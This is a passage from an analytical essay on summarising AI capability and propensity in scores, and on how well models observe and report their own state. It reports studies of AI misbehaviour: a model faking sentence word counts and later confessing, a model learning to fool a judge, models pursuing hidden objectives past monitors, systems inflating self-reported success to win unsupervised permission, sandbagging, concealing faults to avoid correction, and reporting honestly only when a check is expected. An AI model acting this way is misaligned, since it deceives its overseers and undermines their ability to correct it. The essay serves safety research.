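| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | the WILD dataset | almost 70% | about 30% |
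| Epoch AI | models with at least 8 scores, benchmarks from 2023 or later | about 50% | about 50% |

The range partly reflects which tests were included. Epoch AI's data include tests of vision and of operating a computer. Zhu left the one benchmark with images out of the main analysis because too few models had a score on it. Epoch AI also filled in missing scores with estimates from similar models, which could raise or lower the share. The *ADELE technical blog* points out that psychologists needed decades to assemble tests that covered most of human intelligence, and that AI systems may need a different range of tests. The 79 percent share therefore describes twelve particular benchmarks, which might be quite different from a developer's list of dangerous abilities.

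The weakest assumption is probably that the right safeguard rises in proportion to the score. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a small change in a benchmark score can reflect a large change in ability, or the reverse. Stretching part of a scale changes the squared errors, and therefore the losses, even if every model keeps its rank.

### A capability index as a reading rule

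Epoch AI also publishes a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places each model's capability, C, and each benchmark's difficulty, D, on the same scale. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

Here k sets how steep that benchmark's curve is. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get half the marks. Epoch AI uses the fitted curves to turn an index value back into an expected score on each benchmark. The developer in the reporting game has to do the same with a summary score.

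How well a single index captures a benchmark varies a lot. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, the median rank correlation between the index and a benchmark is 0.90, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. If we treat these as ordinary correlations, predicting a benchmark in proportion to the index leaves 19 percent of the variance unexplained for a typical benchmark, 8 percent for the best-fitting one and 79 percent for the worst. A developer whose main concern resembled the worst-fitting benchmark would learn little from the index. The correlations also somewhat overstate the index's fit, because each benchmark is one of its inputs.

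Zhu ran a stricter test on four benchmarks of paid or *agentic* work (carrying out many steps with tools), predicting models' scores on each one from the other eleven benchmarks. The plain average of the eleven explained 77 percent of the variance, and three factors explained 81 percent. So for an ability that an index doesn't include, the index leaves about 23 percent of the loss, and three numbers leave about 19 percent. Three factors did better than the average with linear prediction methods. The average did better with methods based on decision trees, though those predicted less accurately overall.

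### What the first dimension leaves out

Epoch AI found a second component, of borderline statistical significance. Models that score high on it do well at agentic tasks and badly at vision and some mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the analysis's title refers to "Claudiness". This difference could matter a great deal for safeguards, since an unwanted action can do the most damage during long, unsupervised tasks. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* extends the index to four skill axes because the scores seem to have more than one dimension.

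Researchers disagree about how many dimensions AI capability has. In Zhu's summary of earlier work, Ilić and Gignac found one general factor in 591 models on twelve tests, Burnell and colleagues found three in 29 models on 27 tasks, and Maimon and colleagues found eight in 60 models on 44 benchmarks. Part of the disagreement comes from the rules for deciding which factors to keep. A common rule, parallel analysis, keeps a component only if it is larger than random data of the same size would usually produce. Only one component in Zhu's data passes this test, while *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* finds up to three.

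The number of statistically significant components hardly affects the loss from using a single score, because the score also misses components too small to pass a significance test. In Zhu's data, eleven components fail this test, but together they account for a fifth of the variance.

Some of the fifth of the variance that a single score misses is luck, which a longer report couldn't recover either. Each benchmark has a limited number of questions, so luck affects every score, and luck on one benchmark looks like variation unrelated to the others. If half of the missed variance were luck, the meaningful loss would be only about 10 percent of the original variance. Running each benchmark several times would help separate luck from ability.

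### What the developer already knows

Newer and larger models do better at nearly everything, and this accounts for much of the common dimension. Epoch AI notes that models released far apart in time rank in a similar order on almost any benchmark, so benchmarks with results from many years tend to correlate highly. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half of the variation in the leading factor. After Zhu adjusted every score for release date, that factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variance fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, although the margin of error included no change.

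Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in an older set of models was mostly a stand-in for model size. According to Zhu, removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. If there were many tests, all equally correlated, a single score would then leave 52 percent of the loss instead of 36 percent.

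A developer knows the size and age of its own model before reading any report. Only the variation it can't already predict matters in the reporting game, so these adjusted correlations are closer to the relevant ones. To see how this affects the loss, suppose each of twelve abilities has a variance of 1, of which 0.79 comes from a factor common to all twelve and 0.21 is specific to that ability. Suppose also that the model's release date predicts half of the common factor and nothing else.

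| | Date unknown | Date known |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with no report | 12 | 7.26 |
| Loss with the best single score | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| Share of the loss that remains | 19% | 32% |

Knowing the date makes the score less valuable, because the developer already knows part of what it conveys. But the score still falls short of full disclosure by the same amount, 2.31, which comes from variation specific to each ability. A high correlation across many generations of models can therefore make a score look impressive without bringing it closer to full disclosure.

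### When training changes one ability

Correlations across models are weak evidence of what happens when a developer retrains one model for a particular purpose. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the common dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark results would look much the same in both worlds until a developer tried to change one ability alone, since in a deep world the others would change with it.

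The Chinese developer Moonshot tried to reduce the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download, before releasing it. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81 percent of the tasks, while a version trained with that material solved 90.5 percent, so the released model's failure rate was twice as high. It still scored 65.7 percent on a coding benchmark, less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5.

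If the exploit test were one of twelve in a plain average, the cuts would lower the average by 0.8 points. Someone who watched only the average could easily miss them.

The same figures also give some support to the deep view, because general progress raised exploit ability much more than deliberate filtering lowered it. Kimi K3, the earlier model, solved 33.3 percent of the exploit tasks. Without the data cuts, the new model would have gained 57 points over that score, and the cuts reduced the gain by less than 10 points.

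A developer who set Kimi K3's cyber safeguard from its general score would have overestimated its cyber skill and made the safeguard too tight. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that K3 scored close to leading Western models on popular benchmarks but lagged far behind them on cyber tasks and mathematics. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, found that K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, a test of developing software exploits.

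### One success rate for different kinds of work

Averaging over the tasks that an AI system performs creates a similar problem. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. In October, agents completed 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Between 1 August and 18 October, the success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs and serves models.

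The 46 percent figure covers a different period from the other two and groups tasks by length instead of type, so it isn't their average. Still, a manager who planned all human review around that success rate would check the monitoring too much and the serving code too little.

The rate for two-to-four-hour tasks had been 23 percent in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. Such choices can raise the overall rate even if the agents don't improve. If agents succeed at 79 percent of monitoring tasks and 25 percent of the other kind, the overall rate is 52 percent when the two kinds are equally common and 65.5 percent when three quarters of the tasks are monitoring. A report with a separate rate for each kind of task would show no change.

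Using a general index to predict how well AI performs particular work can lead to much larger errors. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the task lengths that forecasters extrapolate from Epoch AI's index with those that agents manage inside OpenAI. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times as long. Naam suggests that the gap arises partly because benchmarks favour tasks with clear-cut answers, while real work is messier. The index may still rank the models correctly, but a developer can't learn from the ranking how long an agent can work unsupervised.

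### Grades by domain

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks the main risks separately instead of combining them into one score: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), OpenAI defines High capabilities as those that could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and Critical capabilities as those that could "introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". A system that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

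The safeguards that a High grade triggers depend on the domain, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* sets out:

| Domain graded High | Security controls | Misuse safeguards for external deployment | Misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cybersecurity | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| AI self-improvement | Yes | No | No |

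OpenAI would know from an overall grade of High that it should tighten security, but not whether it needed protection against misuse, which the separate grades would show. If the framework fixes the safeguards for each combination of grades, the grades are as good as full disclosure for choosing those safeguards, though much less useful for fine adjustments. In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, two models from 2025, OpenAI placed both below High in all three domains, so their grades were identical.

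An earlier version of OpenAI's framework came closer to a single score. Under that version, OpenAI would deploy only models that scored "medium" or below once safeguards were in place. If that rule applied to every category, it effectively reduced a model's several risk scores to the highest one.

A developer can learn more from three coarse grades, one for each domain, than from one exact average if the domains are not too closely correlated. Suppose the three quantities are Gaussian, with equal variances, priorities and correlations, and each gets one of three grades with the best possible cutoffs. The grades leave 19 percent of the original loss, even if the developer interprets each grade separately. The exact average leaves a fraction 2(1 − ρ)/3 of the original loss, where ρ is the correlation between any two of the quantities, so the grades do better when ρ is below about 0.71.

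Epoch AI's benchmarks are close to that point. Their median correlation between categories, such as mathematics and coding, is 0.68, at which an exact average would leave 21 percent. Within a category it is 0.79, at which an exact average would leave 14 percent. OpenAI's real grades are probably less informative than those in this calculation, because the thresholds mark severe risk and aren't meant to divide ordinary models evenly. Such thresholds are reasonable for deciding whether to add a major safeguard.

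Anthropic also rates cyber capability and misalignment risk separately. Misalignment risk concerns what a system tends to do with its abilities, which OpenAI's three tracked domains mostly leave out. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and undermining safeguards among its "Research Categories", for which the company was still developing threat models and tests.

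### Capability and propensity

A *propensity* is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as acting without approval or helping with an attack. The benchmark analyses mostly cover what models can do. Of Zhu's twelve benchmarks, one penalises made-up answers and another measures instruction-following, but none measures whether a model seeks to avoid oversight. A strong common factor in such data is not evidence that dangerous propensities share a factor or that they rise with capability.

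Two comparisons between successive models point in opposite directions:

| Models compared | Measure of skill | Measure of false answers |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro | Exploit tasks solved: 33.3% to 81% | False claims: 23.4% to 8.3% |
| OpenAI's o1 to o3 | Accuracy on questions about people: 47% to 59% | Hallucination rate: 16% to 33% |

The newer model was more capable in both cases, but it made fewer false claims in one and more in the other. Two pairs are far too few to estimate a correlation, and how often a model gives false answers depends on what it knows as well as how it tends to behave. A model that knows more but declines to answer less often could give more right answers and more wrong ones, as o3 did. Even so, the pairs are a reason not to assume that a more capable model behaves either better or worse.

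Kimi K3 also shows how a capability score can hide a model's compliance with harmful requests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 was much weaker than leading US models at offensive cyber tasks, but helped with exploit development and cyber operations without refusing. A developer would want to treat its reassuringly low skill separately from its worrying compliance, because training the model to refuse such requests doesn't require making it less skilled.

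We can calculate how a propensity unrelated to capability changes the loss. We add one propensity with a variance of 1 to the earlier twelve abilities with a correlation of 0.79. The table shows the loss when the developer gives all thirteen quantities the same priority, and when an error about the propensity counts ten times as much as an error about one ability.

| What the system reports | Equal priorities | Propensity counts ten times as much |
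|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 | 22 |
| The average ability | 3.31 | 12.31 |
| The propensity only | 12 | 12 |
| Both numbers | 2.31 | 2.31 |

With equal priorities, a capability index is by far the best single number. When the propensity has a priority of ten, the propensity alone is slightly better than an index of twelve abilities, but either one leaves more than half of the loss. Adding the other number removes about four fifths of the remaining loss. If there were five unrelated propensities, each would need its own number.

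## Whether an AI system can observe and report its own state

The game assumes that the sender sees the state exactly. A self-report needs this assumption, but a benchmark index doesn't, since it measures a model from outside. If the system has only a rough impression of its own skill and tendencies, even a complete and honest report leaves the developer with a loss.

### What the system doesn't know and what the report omits

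Let z be the system's best estimate of one quantity θ, given everything it can observe about itself. If the developer reads the report and sets a safeguard a, the expected loss is

E[(a − θ)²] = E[(θ − z)²] + E[(a − z)²]

The term with θ − z measures what the system doesn't know, and no report can reduce it. The term with a − z measures what the report omits. There is no cross term because the system can't predict its own remaining error, and the report contains nothing the system hasn't observed. The earlier results therefore still hold, with the system's estimates in place of the true state and a fixed loss added.

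If two independent quantities have equal priorities and a variance of 1 each, and self-observation explains half of each variance, then each estimate has a variance of 1/2 and the other 1/2 remains unexplained.

| What the system reports | Loss with perfect self-knowledge | Loss when the system knows half |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 |
| The best single score | 1 | 1.5 |
| Everything it knows | 0 | 1 |

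If self-observation explains a share R of each variance, the loss is 2(1 − R) with full disclosure and 2 − R with the best score, so the advantage of full disclosure is R. When R falls from 1 to 0.5, this advantage halves. A developer therefore loses less by asking for a single score when the system can observe less of its own state.

The best number to ask for can also change when the system observes some parts of its state more accurately than others. With priorities of 4 for θ1 and 1 for θ2, the best single report was θ1. But suppose the system's self-observation explains only 10 percent of the variance of θ1 and 90 percent of the variance of θ2. Reporting its estimate of θ1 then removes 0.4 of the original loss of 5, while reporting its estimate of θ2 removes 0.9. The developer should therefore ask for θ2, which is less important but which the system observes much more accurately.

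The developer also has to know how noisy the system's self-knowledge is. Suppose the system reports a raw impression equal to θ plus independent noise with variance 1. The developer's best estimate of θ is half the reported number, which leaves a loss of 1/2 per quantity. A developer who takes the number literally has a loss of 1 per quantity, the same as with no report.

### Noticing an altered internal state

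Researchers can test self-observation directly by changing something inside a model and asking whether it notices. Lindsey (2026) did this at Anthropic with several Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey recorded a model's activations (the numbers a neural network computes between input and output) while it answered a request to talk about a word, such as "dust", and subtracted the average activations for other words. The difference is a pattern that represents the word. In a different conversation, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought", added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected one.

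A response counted as a success only if the model answered yes, named the right concept and reported the injection before using the word for it. Without the last condition, a model could succeed by inferring the injection from its own odd output. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

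Opus 4.1 did much worse when it wasn't told what to look for. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it showed signs of real detection in 2 of 50 trials. A developer who doesn't yet know which tendency to worry about is closer to this case.

Noticing a change is easier for models than identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for each measure, the results among usable responses were:

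| Model | Detected an injection | Named the right concept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 53.9% | 13.9% |
| Llama | 31.7% | 12.9% |

When Qwen named a specific wrong concept, its output was "apple" 75 percent of the time. The wrong guesses had no evident connection to the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models can detect that something is unusual but can't reliably identify what it is.

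If a system's knowledge of its own risky tendencies works the same way, a one-word warning might convey most of what it knows, and a longer report might add mostly invention. But the warnings can also be false. At one setting where Qwen detected injections well, it also said 29 percent of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

Training strongly affects whether a model reports what it detects. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, detected 10.8 percent of injections with no false alarms. When the researchers removed the internal direction that drives the model's refusals, detection rose to 63.8 percent and false alarms rose to 7.3 percent. If half of the trials contain an injection, the original model's yes-or-no answers explain about 6 percent of the variance in whether one is present, and the altered model's answers explain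 about 35 percent. The model had much more information than it normally reported, perhaps because its training had taught it to deny having thoughts.

The same work traced detection and identification to largely separate parts of the network. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) similarly identified internal components that influence whether a model reports an alteration and what location it reports.

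An injected concept is present at a particular moment, but a tendency to act without approval shows up only across many situations. A model could be good at noticing injected concepts and have no access to that tendency.

### Predicting its own behaviour

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models know their own tendencies by comparing the models' predictions about their behaviour with how they behaved. Their nine behavioural tests covered such things as lying under pressure, cheating on tasks and violating policies. One test measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, separately for each school or university subject. The model also predicted these rates, and the researchers calculated how well the predictions tracked the measured rates across subjects. They tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning.

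A model could predict its own behaviour fairly well just by knowing how AI assistants usually behave. To control for this, the researchers also asked about "capable AI agents in general" and compared each model with the others.

| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Its answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
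| Its answer about AI agents in general, given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself did no better than asking about AI agents in general. Frontier models weren't detectably better at this than smaller ones, although the margin of error leaves room for a small advantage. There were individual differences to report, since on some of the tests most of the reliable variation was specific to the individual model.

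A correlation of 0.24 corresponds to about 6 percent of the variance, though this figure is rough because it comes from squaring an average over many tests. If a system knew that much about each of two quantities, the loss would be 1.88 with full disclosure and 1.94 with the best single score, so the choice between them would hardly matter.

Even that 6 percent includes information the developer could predict without the report. Once Blandfort and Pawar accounted for other models' behaviour, answers based on a description added nothing detectable, and answers based on the exact questions added a little.

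Giving a model a record of its own past behaviour raised its average correlation to 0.19, but a different model with the same record reached 0.28. A developer with such a record could therefore have another model analyse it instead of using a self-report.

Some researchers have tried to teach models self-knowledge. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) reports gains that carry over to tasks outside the training, but attributes them to better modelling of behaviour rather than special access to internal causes. This difference doesn't matter in the reporting game, where any report that varies with the true state is useful. A bigger problem is that training on self-reports can change the state. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of their own behaviour, the models learned to predict some of it, but their behaviour also shifted, so their predictions partly described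 how they had behaved before the training.

### Predicting its own success

Models can report what they are able to do somewhat more accurately than what they tend to do. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at giving higher probabilities to tasks they could solve than to tasks they couldn't.

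More recent tests on longer tasks have also found large gaps:

- In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini model that had finished its tasks put its success rate at 77 percent, when the true rate was 22 percent.
- In *Blind Spots* (2026), three open models predicted their success on command-line tasks before starting. On one benchmark, their predictions were too high by 13, 22 and 38 percentage points, and on a harder one by 15, 24 and 41.

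A developer who knows the size of a constant error can subtract it. A report that doesn't distinguish one case from another is a harder problem. Suppose an agent estimates its chance of success at 77 percent on every task but succeeds on only 22 percent of them. If the developer accepts these estimates, their average squared error is 0.47. Correcting every estimate to 22 percent reduces the error to 0.17, but a developer who knew the success rate could do just as well without the reports.

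A correction for one model's overconfidence may also be wrong for another model. In *Blind Spots*, the most overconfident model would need a correction almost three times as large as the least overconfident one.

A model can be overconfident without wanting to mislead anyone. Barkan and colleagues also offered models a series of contracts that paid a dollar for a solved task and cost a dollar for a failed one. Each model could solve about half of the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. The models chose roughly rationally given their estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts and earned less than they could have. Some learned from their failures to decline more often, though none fully corrected its estimates. Since the errors reduced the models' own earnings in the game, ignorance is a more natural explanation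 than deceit.

All the Claude Sonnet models in the study became more overconfident on average as they worked through multi-step programming tasks.

### One rating or several

If a developer asks for several ratings, the answers may contain less separate information than their number suggests. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight open models rate how happy, interested, focused and impulsive they were during conversations, on a scale from 0 to 9. To measure each state independently, the researchers trained a *probe*, a formula that estimates the state from the model's activations. They checked each probe by pushing the activations in the corresponding direction, which usually changed the model's responses as expected.

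A probe reading taken before the question explained only about 2 percent of the variance in the rating, even in cases where the two were clearly related. A reading taken right after the question explained 13.6 percent in such cases. The question had changed the probed state, typically by about three standard deviations, and a neutral question about the length of the last response changed it just as much. A developer who wants to know the state before the question may therefore get a report on a state the question produced.

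The ratings also moved together even though the probed states didn't. The average correlation between pairs of ratings was 0.23, while the probe readings had a slightly negative correlation before the question and almost none after it. The rating tracked its own probe more closely than the other three probes in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state.

This could mislead a developer about whether one score is enough. If four quantities have equal variance and each pair has a correlation of 0.23, their leading component accounts for 42 percent of the total variance, compared with 25 percent if they are uncorrelated. A developer who analysed only the ratings would conclude that the model's states were more one-dimensional than the probes indicate. The models were small, with at most 27 billion parameters, and probes are imperfect measures, so the exact figures may not apply to larger systems.

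None of these experiments tested whether a single overall rating or a detailed report on the same states led to better decisions. A fairly simple test would be to ask a model for both kinds of report about tendencies researchers had already measured. They could use half of the cases to learn how best to interpret each kind, then compare the losses from the resulting decisions on the other half. Until someone does this, the advantage of detailed self-reports over scores rests on theory and indirect evidence.

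### Training models to admit faults

A model's reports about what it has just done look more promising than its reports about what it would do. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers a request and then writes a separate confession. The confession lists the instructions the model should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything uncertain.

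In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model didn't manage this, but it labeled each sentence "(12)" or "(18)" as though it had. In its confession, it marked the instruction as not followed and wrote that the counts were wrong.

During training, a separate reward depends only on how honest the confession is. Admitting a violation doesn't lower the reward for the original answer, so the model has nothing to gain in training by hiding it. OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour and found that, on average, it broke an instruction and failed to confess 4.4 percent of the time. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all cases, not of violations, so if the model broke instructions in a fifth of cases, it would have failed to confess 22 percent of its violations.

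OpenAI also trained a model with a judge that was easy to fool. The model learned to trick the judge in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate. OpenAI's explanation is that a truthful account with evidence is usually easier to produce than a coherent invented one. Most of the violations that the confessions missed came from real confusion, such as ambiguous instructions. The experiment was small, and OpenAI calls it a proof of concept.

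The accuracy figures count only whether the model admitted a violation, so they don't show how much the itemised list adds to a yes or no. But the list identifies which instruction the model broke, and the developer can check this by counting the words in a sentence.

Training a model to admit small faults may make it more likely to admit serious ones. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4.1 to make occasional factual mistakes and then admit them. They then gave it tasks in which it had to pursue a hidden objective without a monitor noticing. When questioned afterwards, the model tended to reveal the objective despite instructions to conceal it. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) directly trains models to describe behaviours they learned in earlier training. The paper does not settle whether the models do this by observing themselves.

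A confession describes an action that the model can reread in the conversation. A tendency is harder to report, but a developer could estimate one by collecting confessions over many tasks.

### When the report decides something the reporter wants

OpenAI's method depends on rewarding honesty separately from everything else. Otherwise, training can give a system an interest in the consequences of its report, even if it began with its developer's preferences.

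Take a system that reports its probability of completing a task safely. The usual way to reward accuracy is the *Brier score*, a penalty equal to the squared gap between the report r and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true probability is p, the expected penalty is

(r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The system can't change p(1 − p), so it minimizes its penalty by reporting r = p. Exaggerating by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the penalty, and exaggerating by 0.3 adds 0.09.

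Suppose the developer also uses the report to decide whether the system may act without supervision, and training has made the system value that permission for its own sake. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) gives an example in which permission is worth 0.09 in units of the Brier penalty. The developer wants to approve systems whose true probability of success is at least 0.4.

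If the developer approves every report of 0.4 or more, a system at 0.2 will report 0.4, because exaggerating lowers its payoff by only 0.04, less than permission adds. Every system above 0.1 gets permission this way. If all values of p are equally likely, the developer wrongly approves 30 percent of systems and loses a quarter of the benefit that perfect screening would bring.

The developer can correct the decisions by raising the threshold to 0.7. A system at 0.4 would then have to exaggerate by 0.3 to get permission, and it would lose exactly as much by exaggerating as it would gain from permission, so systems below 0.4 no longer try to reach the threshold.

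| True probability of success | Report when the bar is 0.7 | Permission? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | The truth | No |
| From 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Above 0.7 | The truth | Yes |

Every decision is now right, but many reports are inaccurate. Systems that report 0.7 have an average true probability of 0.55, so someone who used the number to decide how many people should be on call would plan for too few failures.

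Lovén and Tarkoma prove that this conflict is unavoidable in a wide range of cases. Any rule that screens perfectly makes some systems exaggerate, whichever standard accuracy score their training uses. If permission is valuable enough, no rule based on the report can screen perfectly, and the developer must use a second-best rule. In the example, this happens when permission is worth more than 0.36, because a system just below 0.4 would then gain even by claiming that success is certain.

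A system that truly shared its developer's preferences wouldn't do this, because it would want permission only when the developer should give it. The problem comes from rewarding the system for getting permission itself. Developers could do so by accident, for instance by rewarding an agent for finishing tasks when only approved agents can finish them.

A system will again report honestly if nothing it values depends on the report, but then the developer can't act on the report in any way that matters to the system. OpenAI's separate reward meets this condition during training. After training, a developer will presumably want to correct the faults a model confesses, so a model that had come to care about avoiding correction would again have a reason to hide them.

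### Checking that preferences are shared

A developer who sees only a system's score can't tell whether the system shares the developer's preferences. An inflated score of 0.7 looks the same as an honest 0.7 from a better system. Comparing scores with outcomes can reveal the inflation, but Lovén and Tarkoma note that the number of outcomes needed grows with the inverse square of the inflation's size. Detecting an inflation of 0.03 takes about a hundred times as many outcomes as detecting one of 0.3.

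The earlier check, which uses measured cases to estimate how strongly the score depends on each quantity, assumed that the system observes its own state perfectly. If the developer's priorities are 4 and 1, a ratio of 1 to 4 then indicates a system with the opposite priorities. But suppose the system shares the developer's priorities, and its self-observation explains only 5 percent of the variance of θ1, its hacking skill, and 80 percent of the variance of θ2. The score's dependence on each quantity shrinks in proportion to the variance explained, so the ratio becomes 4 × 0.05 to 1 × 0.8, which is also 1 to 4. The check therefore can't distinguish this system from one that observes itself perfectly but has the opposite priorities.

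With a detailed report, the developer can distinguish these two cases by comparing each reported estimate with the measured value. The comparison shows that the system estimates θ1 poorly and θ2 well.

Detailed reports also take less work to check. To verify a total of ten tendencies, the developer has to measure all ten, and the total can still be right when two errors cancel out. With a list, the developer can measure a few items chosen at random. If the system has falsified one item out of ten, measuring two gives a 20 percent chance of catching it, and the system can't predict which two the developer will pick.

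A system that wants the same safeguards as its developer has no reason to distort a full list, however it weighs the errors. The list therefore can't show whether the system shares the developer's priorities, but the developer no longer needs to know. The developer still needs to check whether the system wants different safeguards. If it does, its estimates should be wrong in a consistent direction. When a system with shared preferences reports an estimate of 3, the true values in such cases should average 3. If they average 5 for every dangerous tendency, the system may want looser safeguards than its developer does.

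Such a pattern is grounds for suspicion but not proof. Blandfort and Pawar found that models gave rates of harmful behaviour 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap could come from a motive to look safe or from a mistaken self-image, and their experiments couldn't fully separate the two. Models also overestimated themselves in the contract game, where doing so cost them money.

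All these checks need a way to learn the true state without relying on the system's report, and their results apply to unchecked cases only if the system reports in the same way there. A system that could recognise a check might report honestly only when it expected one. Independent evidence may also become harder to get, because the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.
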